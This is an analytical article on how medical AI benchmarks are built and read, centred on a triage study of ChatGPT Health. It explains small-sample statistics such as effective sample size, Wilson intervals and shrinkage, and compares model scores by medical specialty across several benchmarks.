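The gap between tasks was much larger. After each question, Kim and colleagues asked the models which sections of which summaries supported the answer. GPT-5.4 chose the right sections 88.4% of the time, about 10 points below its accuracy on the medical questions themselves. Across all 24 models, the average gap was 22 points. GPT-5.4 answered every medical question correctly for 87% of patients, but it got every answer and every source right for only 38%.

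## ChatGPT Health's emergency errors and the problem of small samples

The Finnish question about drug treatment before surgery had 75 answers, one for each patient. A widely reported test of ChatGPT Health, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for health questions on January 7, 2026, had almost as many answers about emergencies, but they covered only two patients. In the headline result, the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it advised less urgent care than the patient needed.

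### Sixty vignettes and 960 responses

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues turned each of 30 patient scenarios into two vignettes, or short cases. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as lab results and vital signs.

They then varied four details of each vignette: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether the patient passed on a misleading opinion (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious), and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Each detail had two settings, so each of the 60 vignettes had 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses.

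ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally have asked a question first. Three physicians set the reference answers. For half the vignettes they accepted a single level, and for the other half either of two neighboring levels. These are the results for the vignettes with a single right level:

| Right level | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
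|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |

Accuracy was highest at the two middle levels, a pattern Ramaswamy and colleagues call an inverted U. They suggest the training data may contain too few cases at the extremes. The errors at level A were less dangerous because the chatbot mostly advised a doctor's visit and never sent these patients to the emergency department.

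The physicians accepted either level C or level D (emergency) for some conditions that readers might assume require D, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut. ChatGPT Health chose C in 72.7% of the responses where both were acceptable, and none of these counted as errors.

### Two patients behind the 52%

All 64 emergency responses are about two patients, one having an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The supplementary tables of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) give the count for each vignette:

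| Patient | With test results | Symptoms and history only | Total under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 (15.6%) |
| Both | 18 of 32 | 15 of 32 | 33 of 64 (51.6%) |

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health identified slightly high carbon dioxide in the patient's blood, an early sign of respiratory failure. It then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

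The 51.6% is the average of a case the chatbot nearly always got wrong and one it usually got right, so it describes neither. It has also led to some imprecise reporting. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot didn't tell patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to go to the hospital, but the chatbot told them to go in 27 of 32 responses.

During peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these responses lowers the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Accuracy on emergencies rises to 83%, above the 77% for level C, so the results no longer form an inverted U with a drop in accuracy for emergencies.

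The 17% isn't the chatbot's true error rate either. The researchers deliberately chose classic cases for the new test and ran them more than two weeks later, possibly on an updated version of the product. Both figures depend on how many easy and hard emergencies the test includes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues think the chatbot recognizes classic emergencies but misses those where the danger is in how the illness is likely to develop. The asthma case would fit this explanation, but the diabetic ketoacidosis case is weaker evidence for it, since the chatbot never under-triaged that patient when given only symptoms and history.

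### Under-triage by clinical domain

The study also breaks down results by clinical domain for the 480 responses where only one level was correct. The patients in the second column come from matching the domains to the study's list of cases.

| Domain | Patients and right level | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary | Asthma attack (D) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) | 0% |
| Hematology | Low platelet count (B) | 7 of 32 (21.9%) | 0% |
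| Metabolic | Diabetic ketoacidosis (D) | 5 of 32 (15.6%) | 0% |
| Hepatology | Raised liver enzymes (B) | 1 of 32 (3.1%) | 0% |
| Oncology and musculoskeletal | Back pain with other symptoms (C) | 1 of 32 (3.1%) | 0% |
| Psychiatry | Passive suicidal thoughts (C), psychosis (C) | 1 of 64 (1.6%) | 17.2% |
| Cardiac | Chest pain (C), palpitations (A) | 0 of 64 | 34.4% |
| Ear, nose and throat, and neurology | Facial weakness (C) | 0 of 32 | 68.8% |
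| Dermatology | Growing mole (B) | 0 of 32 | 3.1% |
| Endocrine | Mild thyroid deficiency (B) | 0 of 32 | 0% |
| Gastrointestinal | Rectal bleeding (A) | 0 of 32 | 96.9% |
| Infectious disease | Sore throat (A) | 0 of 32 | 40.6% |
| Urology | Blood in urine after exercise (A) | 0 of 32 | 59.4% |

Eleven of the 13 domains contain only one patient. The 87.5% for pulmonary medicine is therefore the result for one asthma attack, and doesn't measure how ChatGPT Health handles pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung.

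The chatbot could not have under-triaged the only gastrointestinal, infectious disease or urology patient, because each belongs at level A and no advice is less urgent than staying at home. The zeros for these domains are therefore guaranteed, yet a hospital that read the table as a safety ranking would put gastroenterology among the safest. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that the domains are too small to compare.

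### What the reviewers objected to

*Nature Medicine* published the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies as a *Peer Review File*. One reviewer doubted that tidy vignettes written by clinicians resemble what patients type, and argued that someone in a real emergency would probably call 911. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some people will ask a free chatbot anyway, and that OpenAI's own health benchmark, HealthBench, includes emergency referrals. They added that real messages are often incomplete, so the chatbot would probably do no better with them, but they had no data on real messages to test this.

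Another reviewer worried that a major claim depended on only four emergency vignettes, and that requiring the chatbot to answer with a letter might hide advice it would give in its own words. The researchers conceded that so few vignettes limit the precision of the failure rate, but argued that the failures were unambiguous and dangerous. They also cited the textbook emergencies in their reply. They kept the letter format because it makes scoring consistent, but listed it as a limitation and had not tried any other wording.

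The second reviewer was still not fully satisfied with the revised paper, noting that the emergencies covered only two conditions, that most of the misses came from asthma, and that the chatbot seemed to do better than the paper suggested. The reviewer also objected that reporting 960 responses made the sample seem larger than it was, since the variations barely changed the chatbot's answers.

The published text names both conditions and says that other acute illnesses remain untested, but its abstract gives the 52% without saying that it comes from two patients. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) has since repeated the figure without that detail, citing under-triage of "51.6% of clear emergency vignettes", although there were only four such vignettes.

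### OpenAI's reply and later tests

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT Health performs in real situations. Medical Economics reported that the company said the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The company also said only a limited number of users had access while it worked on safety.

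Follow-up questions help only if the chatbot asks them. Hua and colleagues gave 11 models patient messages in stages and let them reply freely. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models asked in only 33.5% of responses, even when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented. ChatGPT Health may behave differently, but OpenAI needs evidence from conversations with the product to support its argument.

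No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on ChatGPT Health itself. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on OpenEvidence, a platform for physicians, and found that it erred on the safe side. Two of these researchers had also worked on the original study.

The most detailed follow-up is by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave one version of each of the 60 vignettes to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models got 81.8% right, close to ChatGPT Health's 80.0% on the same versions. The researchers also rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words, and let the models answer in prose instead of with a letter. These are the under-triage rates on the four emergency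 vignettes:

| Wording of the vignette | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The same six models can therefore look three times as dangerous in one format as in another. Every miss in the bottom-right cell was advice that two language-model judges classified as C. For diabetic ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high. A patient who followed that advice might be safe, but the scale has no level for same-day care. The models wrote new answers for each format, so the experiment can't fully separate a change in advice from a change in scoring.

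In every format, the models usually failed to send the asthma patient to the emergency department when they had only symptoms and history, doing so in at most 4 of 12 runs. But the clinician who audited the follow-up thought level C was acceptable for this patient. If C were accepted in both asthma vignettes, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate would fall to 5 of 32, or 16%. One clinician's opinion doesn't outweigh three physicians and the guidelines they used, but 28 of the 33 misses depend on whether C is acceptable.

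### Near-copies and effective sample size

The reviewer's complaint about the 960 responses concerns a familiar statistical problem. Responses to the same vignette tend to be right or wrong together, so each extra one adds less information than a response about a new patient would.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), measures this similarity. It is 0 if responses to the same vignette are no more alike than responses to different ones, and 1 if all responses to a vignette always agree. Suppose each vignette has m responses, and a single response has variance σ². The variance of their average is

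(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent responses would give σ²/m. The part in square brackets is the design effect, which comes from each response being correlated with the m − 1 others. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would be equally informative. For 64 responses in groups of 16, it works out as follows:

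| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 |
| 0.05 | 1 + 15 × 0.05 = 1.75 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 1 + 15 × 0.95 = 15.25 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 among the 16 versions reduces the effective sample size by almost half. When the correlation is close to 1, the 16 versions provide little more information than one.

The standard method, which compares variation between vignettes with variation within them, gives a ρ of about 0.62 for the actual counts of 13, 15, 5 and 0 misses out of 16. The design effect is then about 10, so the 64 responses carry about as much information as six independent ones. But each patient appears in two vignettes, so the responses can also be grouped by patient. This raises ρ to about 0.67 and lowers the effective sample size to about three, although an estimate of ρ from only two patients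 is little more than a guess.

The effective sample size depends on the question. The 28 misses in 32 responses are strong evidence that ChatGPT Health mishandles this asthma patient. The 16 versions are also a sensible way to study the effect of a friend's opinion, because they compare each vignette with itself. But they provide little evidence about emergencies in general. One response about each of 64 different emergencies would take the same number of queries and tell us far more about that.

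Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for clustering in their hypothesis tests. They also used a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole vignettes at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result. They report no interval for the 51.6%, but a bootstrap by patient can be done by hand. A quarter of the draws contain the asthma patient twice and give 87.5%, a quarter contain the diabetic patient twice and give 15.6%, and the rest contain both and give 51.6%. A 95% interval therefore runs from 16% to 88%, the whole range of possible bootstrap results.

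A larger study shows the same effect less dramatically. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested each chatbot on 28 emergency vignettes. They under-triaged 23 of 415 usable responses, or 5.5%. The published 95% interval, which allows for clustering by chatbot and type of case, is 1.8% to 15.9%. Treating the responses as independent would narrow it to 3.7% to 8.2%. The published interval is about as wide as one from 42 independent responses.

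Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for shared scenarios when they compared formats. The p-value of 0.020 for one of their main comparisons may therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Intervals for small topics

Even without clustering, a topic with few questions needs a confidence interval that works for small samples. The textbook 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed error rate and n is the number of questions. It fails when a model makes 0 errors in 10 questions, because the interval then has zero width and wrongly implies that the true error rate is exactly 0.

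The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed result, calculating the expected scatter from the true rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses in respiratory medicine, the domain in which ChatGPT Health did worst. With p = 0.08 and n = 50, the interval has a center of 0.110 and a half-width of 0.078. If the responses were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The textbook formula gives 0.5% to 15.5%, which is too low at both ends.

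Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11 of the 50, with a Wilson interval of 13% to 35%. The overlap between the two intervals doesn't show that the models are equally safe. Both answered the same questions, so a paired comparison, based on the questions where only one of them failed, would be more sensitive.

#### No failures in 128 responses

When a model makes no errors in a test, the rule of three estimates the highest failure rate that is still plausible. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n.

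For the 128 responses to textbook emergencies, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/128, or 2.3%. But these responses cover only four conditions. If the versions of each condition always succeed or fail together, n is 4. The rule is a poor approximation for such a small n, and solving (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05 exactly gives an upper limit of 53%. If ChatGPT Health failed on half of all textbook emergencies, it would still have about a 6% chance of passing these four.

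Both limits also assume that the conditions are a random sample of textbook emergencies, but the researchers picked them, and no formula can correct for that. With a random sample, showing that a model fails on fewer than 1% of emergencies would take about 300 independent cases with no failures.

### False alarms among many topics

Splitting a benchmark into topics gives chance more opportunities to produce a bad-looking score. Suppose a model is equally good at 20 topics, and someone tests each for a difference from the average at the usual 5% level. The expected number of false alarms is 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is

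1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A model's lowest topic score is especially misleading. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in all 20 topics, and each topic has 20 questions. The model has a 4.3% chance of scoring 75% or lower in any one topic, but a 59% chance of scoring that low in at least one. A report that named the model's weakest topic would therefore, more often than not, show a shortfall of at least 15 points that doesn't exist.

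The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 topics, a difference is significant only if its p-value is below 0.0025. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Holm–Bonferroni, a slightly less strict version, for eight planned tests. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 8, the next smallest by 7, and so on.

Only one result remained statistically significant after correction. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, a misleading opinion from someone else raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. The next smallest p-value was 0.109 before correction and 0.76 after.

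In one of the study's examples, a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis had test results, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged the Black patient in 4 of 8 responses and the white patient in 1 of 8. This gap could easily mislead, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 28% of the time, even if the responses were independent. Across all the urgent and emergency cases with a single correct triage level, the counts were 19 of 112 for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients, a difference of three responses, the same as in this one vignette. The results don't rule out racial bias, because they are compatible with a difference of up to about 14 percentage points.

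A strict correction makes real failures harder to detect, which is a drawback in safety testing. Testers can instead write new questions on any topic where a model scores badly, and use only those to judge its accuracy on that topic.

In one vignette from the same study, a patient had suicidal thoughts that included a method. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses without lab results and in none of the 16 with normal lab results, which seemed to show that lab results suppressed the banner. A reviewer asked for more cases, and the researchers reported results for seven patients in all. For one, the banner appeared in 16 of 16 responses with lab results and 7 of 16 without. For four others, it never appeared. The researchers dropped that explanation and concluded that the banner was unpredictable.

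They also concluded that the banner appeared more often for patients who had not mentioned a method, but this is much less certain. Of the three patients who had active suicidal thoughts and mentioned a method, only one ever got the banner, and the same was true of the three who mentioned no method.

### Pulling small topics toward the average

A hierarchical model deals with many small topics by estimating them together. It assumes that their true error rates vary around a common average, and uses the data to estimate how widely. Each topic's estimate is then a compromise between its own score and the average:

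estimate = w × (topic's error rate) + (1 − w) × (average error rate)

In a simple version, the weight w is n / (n + K), where n is the number of questions in the topic and K is the variance of a single question's result divided by the variance of the true rates across topics. The estimate for a large topic stays close to the topic's own score, while the estimate for a small one moves most of the way to the average, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage.

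Imagine a benchmark with an average error rate of 5%, on which the topics' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. Then K is (0.05 × 0.95) / 0.03², or about 53. Two topics both have an observed error rate of 40%:

| Questions in topic | Errors | Weight on topic's own score | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 0.90 | 37% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.16 | 11% |

Shrinkage usually makes the estimates more accurate as a group. Most extreme scores in small topics are partly due to chance, like the false 75% in the earlier example, and moving them toward the average corrects for that.

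But the small topic may really have a 40% error rate, and the 11% in the table would make that look like a mild weakness. A model that does well on almost everything else can still be bad at recognizing a worsening asthma attack, and then the assumption that topics resemble each other is wrong for the topic that matters most. Allowing for clustering would lower the estimate further. If the ten questions were near-copies worth only two independent ones, the weight would fall to 0.04 and the estimate to about 6%, close to the benchmark's average.

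Some hierarchical models assume a distribution with heavier tails, which allows for an occasional extreme topic and shrinks its estimate less. These models still need enough data to distinguish an extreme topic from chance variation. It would be safer to report the raw count, the number of distinct patients and the unshrunken interval next to each estimate. Four errors in ten questions gives a Wilson interval of 17% to 69% if the questions are independent. Even the low end is more than three times the benchmark's average error rate, so the topic needs more questions before anyone relies on the 11% estimate.

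## Scores by medical specialty in current benchmarks

Eleven of the 13 clinical domains in the ChatGPT Health study contained only one patient. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have dozens or hundreds of questions per specialty, which makes comparing specialties more reasonable. Many of them ask for free-text answers, so their specialty scores also depend on the grading method.

### Points for physician-written criteria

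HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the replies, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion describes one expectation and has a positive or negative number of points. A language model, GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is

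points for the criteria met / total positive points available

In an invented example, a doctor asks how to treat high blood pressure in a pregnant patient. A reply earns 8 points for naming a suitable drug, 5 for giving a target blood pressure and 7 for listing warning signs. It loses 10 for recommending an ACE inhibitor, which can harm the fetus. A reply that names a suitable drug and a target scores 13 out of 20, or 65%. If it also offers an ACE inhibitor as an alternative, it scores 3 out of 20, or 15%. Subtracting points for dangerous advice is an improvement on F1, which fell by only nine points when a model left out the word "no".

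However, the number of points each criterion carries is a matter of judgment. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, criticizes HealthBench for setting its weights by hand without a clear rationale. If the physicians who wrote the neurology criteria were stricter than those who wrote the dermatology criteria, models would score lower on neurology even if their answers were equally good.

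Physicians have checked the grading, but mainly on general criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes 60,896 physician grades based on 34 criteria that many conversations share. In the HealthBench material the paper used, 85% of the criteria each applied to a single conversation, and specialist knowledge is most likely to matter for these criteria.

HealthBench groups its conversations by theme. *Health-SCORE* (2026) lists seven themes: emergency referrals, context seeking, responding under uncertainty, response depth, expertise-tailored communication, health data tasks and global health. Most of these describe what a good reply has to do, not a field of medicine, so a score for emergency referrals can combine results from conversations about asthma attacks and strokes.

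HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark, has 525 cases based on clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) divides them by specialty and also into 236 consultations, 147 research questions and 142 writing tasks. In 191 cases, the clinician was trying to make the model fail. The scoring subtracts about 3 points for every 1,000 characters in an answer beyond the first 2,000. Answers written by physicians averaged 43.7%, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model is wrong half the time.

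### Ten current models on HealthBench Professional

*InclusionMed* (November 2026) has the most recent specialty scores. It tested 22 models on five benchmarks and broke down the HealthBench Professional results by specialty for the ten best. It left out the original HealthBench because eight trial models scored too similarly to tell apart.

Language models labeled each case with one specialty and one body system, with some human review. These are the results for six of the 14 body-system categories:

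| Category | Median of ten models | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary | 66.8 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 57.6 | 52.9 |
| Immune and lymphatic | 54.0 | 65.8 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 20.8 |
| Cardiovascular | 52.4 | 60.5 | 57.5 | 47.7 | 37.6 |
| Blood | 50.6 | 66.4 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 30.1 |
| Digestive | 44.5 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 40.1 | 23.9 |
| Systemic or multisystem | 42.2 | 55.4 | 39.3 | 43.4 | 30.7 |

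Systemic and multisystem cases, which involve the whole body or several organ systems, had the lowest median score of all 14 categories. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on them, at 55.4, but this was its lowest score in any category.

The models split into two groups, which the median doesn't show. Only five of the ten models did worst on multisystem cases (the two GPT models, the two Claude models and Gemini 4 Argon). The other five did worst on the immune and lymphatic systems, where Claude Opus 5.5 had its best score. No model scored near the immune and lymphatic median of 54.0, since none scored between 43.1 and 64.9.

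The low multisystem scores may mean that models have trouble combining findings from several organs. A full answer to such a case may also need to be longer, which lowers the score, or the criteria may be stricter. Scores for physicians' own answers in each category would help separate these explanations, but *InclusionMed* doesn't report any.

#### Psychiatry and safety

Psychiatry had the lowest median score of the six named specialties, at 49.4, just below pediatrics at 49.9. Obstetrics and gynecology had the highest, at 60.6. Psychiatry was the weakest of the six for five models, but it was GPT-6 Astra's second-best, at 70.2.

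A model's psychiatry score may depend more on how it handles risky requests than on its knowledge of psychiatry. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 15.5 points below GPT-6 Astra in internal medicine, but 40.2 points below in psychiatry and 41.5 below on cases about safety and ethics. The three models with the lowest psychiatry scores also had the lowest safety and ethics scores. Testing this explanation would require knowing how many of the psychiatry cases are also safety cases.

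Scores varied more by type of task than by specialty. Median scores ranged from 47.0 for medical calculations to 69.1 for communicating with patients, a gap of 22 points, compared with a gap of 11 points between psychiatry and obstetrics.

These medians also come from fairly few cases. All five benchmarks together have at most 64 psychiatry cases and 97 multisystem cases, so HealthBench Professional alone can't have more.

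#### A change of instructions

A specialty ranking can change even when the underlying model doesn't. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, at the company TietAI, built a medical assistant from Google's Gemini models. They then added a rule requiring it to use a fixed template when a request for a document contained little information. On HealthBench Professional, the assistant's overall score fell 2.5 points, from 61.0% to 58.5%, but its surgery score rose 22 points and its rheumatology score fell 22.

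Cruz and Rey-Blanco report this comparison for nine specialties. The weakest was surgery before the change and pediatrics after it. They think the template suited procedural specialties but hindered advice and diagnosis. Some of the change in scores is probably due to chance, since there were only 17 surgery cases and 8 in rheumatology.

### Forum cases, rare cases and numerical facts

For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 2,756 cases from four online medical communities in English and Chinese. They add new cases every week so that models can't have seen all of them in training. Software turns a verified physician's reply to each case into about six criteria.

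The best of 38 models, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. Across 38 specialties, models generally did better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine, and worse in dentistry, pediatric surgery, and allergy and immunology. The number of cases varies greatly by specialty. Gastroenterology has 375, while the average is 73.

In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on patients whom standard guidelines don't cover. For their benchmark, OGCaReBench, they made 639 questions from published case reports, changed details such as the patient's age, and had physicians check the questions. Each question describes a case up to a decision and asks for the next step.

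GPT-5.2 answered 56.0% of questions correctly overall, 72.0% in basic science (18 of 25) and 23.5% in neurology (4 of 17). These small samples give wide 95% Wilson intervals of 52% to 86% for basic science and 10% to 47% for neurology. The difference is probably not all chance, but comparing the highest and lowest scores among 11 specialties exaggerates it.

Neurology was the weakest specialty for eight of the nine models that Lee and colleagues tested. This agreement is not strong evidence of a general weakness in neurology, because all nine models answered the same 17 questions. Their shared failures show that these questions are hard, but a different set of neurology questions might not be.

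#### Small gaps on uniform questions

Differences between specialties can also be much smaller. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, 2025) describes EBMQA, a set of 105,222 short multiple-choice questions that software generated from a database of medical studies. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now outdated, answered about 24,500 of them. Kahun, which owns the database, funded the study and employs most of its authors.

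On questions with numerical answers, such as how often a disease causes a certain symptom, the median gap between the best and worst groups was 7 points. The groups include some based on other characteristics, such as question length and how common a disease is, so this figure doesn't measure differences between specialties alone.

By the reported counts, accuracy varied across medical disciplines by 11 points for Claude 3 Opus and 7 for GPT-4. Cancer was Claude's best discipline, with 69% correct, and GPT-4's worst, with 53%. But models could answer "I do not know", and accuracy covers only the questions they attempted. GPT-4 gave more correct answers on cancer than Claude because it attempted more questions, getting 704 of 1,316 right compared with Claude's 676 of 984.

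Avnat contrasts these small gaps with an earlier study of exam questions, in which GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 17% to 75% across disciplines. EBMQA's questions all come from a few templates, which may have narrowed the gaps, whereas exam questions can vary in format as well as in subject.

### A benchmark made of failures

Another approach is to test a single area of medicine. For *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025), 17 experts, including physicians, pharmacists and researchers, wrote 345 questions about women's health. Each question went to one of 13 models, chosen at random. The experts judged 96 of the answers incorrect, and only those 96 questions went into the benchmark. All 13 models then answered the 96 questions, and about 60% of their answers failed.

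| Specialty | Questions | Failure rate across 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 3 | 76.9% |
| Oncology | 11 | 67.8% |
| Emergency medicine | 24 | 59.9% |
| Primary care | 17 | 57.5% |
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 41 | 56.7% |

The failure rate on the experts' original questions was 28% (96 of 345), and the 60% isn't an estimate of how often the models are wrong about women's health. The 28% is also uncertain, because Gruber and colleagues say that the experts submitted 143 failures, of which reviewers approved 96. If all 143 came from the same 345 questions, the experts originally rejected 41% of the answers. The experts wrote the questions for a benchmark, so neither the 28% nor the 41% necessarily applies to the questions patients ask.

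Keeping only the questions that a model failed also makes the ranking of specialties unreliable. Suppose that in specialty A, models have a 30% chance of getting any question wrong each time they answer it. In specialty B, every model always gets the same 30% of questions wrong and the rest right. Before selection, the expected error rate is 30% in both. If researchers keep only the questions that one model failed and retest the models, the expected error rate is still 30% in A but 100% in B. A specialty can therefore have a higher error rate after selection because models fail on the same questions, even if they don't fail more often overall.

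Grading may have pushed the rates in the other direction. In the second round, one evaluator counted an answer as a failure only if it repeated the exact error the experts had found in the original answer, so new mistakes didn't count.

The failure rates therefore can't be used to estimate everyday error. They also can't easily be corrected, because calculating ordinary rates by specialty requires knowing how many of the original 345 questions belonged to each one, and Gruber and colleagues give specialty counts only for the 96 they kept. The benchmark is still useful for checking whether a new model repeats known mistakes. On those 96 questions, GPT-5 failed 47% and Ministral-8B failed 73%.

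### Whether benchmarks agree on weak specialties

Scores also differ between specialties on four more benchmarks. *Hx2Dx* (2026) tests diagnosis through conversation, and *MEDSYN* (2026) tests diagnosis from several kinds of evidence. ClinMM-Bench, described in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), combines text with images. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) uses Spain's exam for entry to specialist training.

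| Benchmark | Kind of question | Where models did worst |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | Clinicians' requests | Psychiatry, pediatrics |
| LiveMedBench | Cases from medical forums | Dentistry, pediatric surgery, allergy and immunology |
| OGCaReBench | Next step in a rare case | Neurology |
| EBMQA | Numerical facts | Urinary and genital disorders (Claude 3 Opus), cancer (GPT-4) |
| Women's Health Benchmark | Questions a model had failed | Neurology |
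| Hx2Dx | Diagnosis through conversation | Pulmonology |
| MEDSYN | Diagnosis from several kinds of evidence | Obstetrics, gynecology and pediatrics (proprietary models) |
| ClinMM-Bench | Diagnosis with images | Radiology, internal medicine |
| Spanish exam | Multiple choice | Radiology and nuclear medicine |

The weakest specialty mostly differs from one benchmark to another. Neurology is the weakest on two benchmarks, but these have only 20 neurology questions in total. On ClinMM-Bench, models did best in neurology, and on HealthBench Professional, the nervous system had the sixth-highest median score of the 14 categories.

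Other specialties also rank differently from one benchmark to another. Gastroenterology was among the strongest specialties on LiveMedBench, but the digestive system had the second-lowest median score on HealthBench Professional. Obstetrics and gynecology had the highest median score of the six named specialties on HealthBench Professional, but proprietary models did poorly on it in MEDSYN.

Pediatrics and radiology are partial exceptions. Pediatrics or pediatric surgery was a weak area on three benchmarks, though pediatrics was Claude 4.5 Sonnet's best specialty on OGCaReBench, based on 14 questions. Models did badly in radiology on ClinMM-Bench and the Spanish exam. Both include images, so the models may have trouble interpreting images rather than lack knowledge of radiology.

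Specialty rankings are often much more consistent across models within a single benchmark than they are across benchmarks. On *Hx2Dx*, the order of specialties was broadly similar across seven models, and six scored below 35% in pulmonology. But the models all diagnosed the same 55 pulmonology patients. Similar results from different models on the same questions are weaker evidence about a specialty than similar results from benchmarks with different questions.

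Some of the disagreement comes from the specialty labels. *InclusionMed* puts about half of its tasks under internal medicine, while other benchmarks divide many of the same diseases among cardiology, nephrology and other specialties. The models also span more than two years of progress. Researchers could separate these causes more easily by running the same current models on several benchmarks and sorting all the questions with one set of labels.

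Specialty differences still matter when choosing a model. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which combines cases from three sources, found that accuracy often varied as much between specialties as between model families. But specialties with low scores on one benchmark don't reliably have low scores on another.

Results are more consistent across benchmarks for one skill, gathering and clarifying information. On HealthBench Professional, seven of the ten models did worst on the criteria for this skill. On LiveMedBench, even the best models often gave advice without asking for missing details.

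### The scarce-text explanation

Researchers often suggest that models do badly in a specialty because their training data contained little text about it. Yan and colleagues write that the strong results in gastroenterology and emergency medicine "likely" reflect plentiful training data, and that niche surgical fields have less. Gruber and colleagues suggest something similar about women's health. Neither group measured how much text on each subject the training data contained.

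Some results don't fit well with the explanation that models do better on subjects with more text about them. The digestive system ranked second from last on HealthBench Professional, which is hard to explain if plentiful text about digestive diseases makes models good at gastroenterology. Within women's health, a supposedly neglected subject, obstetrics and gynecology had the lowest failure rate, although it is the specialty most devoted to that subject. This second result is weak evidence because of how the questions were selected.

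Yan and colleagues' error analysis also suggests that most of GPT-5.2's worst answers had causes other than missing knowledge. The researchers had GPT-4.1 classify the causes of GPT-5.2's 100 lowest-scoring answers. It attributed 8 to missing or outdated knowledge, 35 to ignoring details about the patient and 28 to applying guidelines too rigidly. When GPT-5.2 could look up medical information for recent cases, its score rose only from 36.8% to 37.2%, while Qwen3-14B, a much weaker model, gained 6.8 points. But these results combine all specialties, so they don't rule out a lack of knowledge in dentistry or pediatric surgery.

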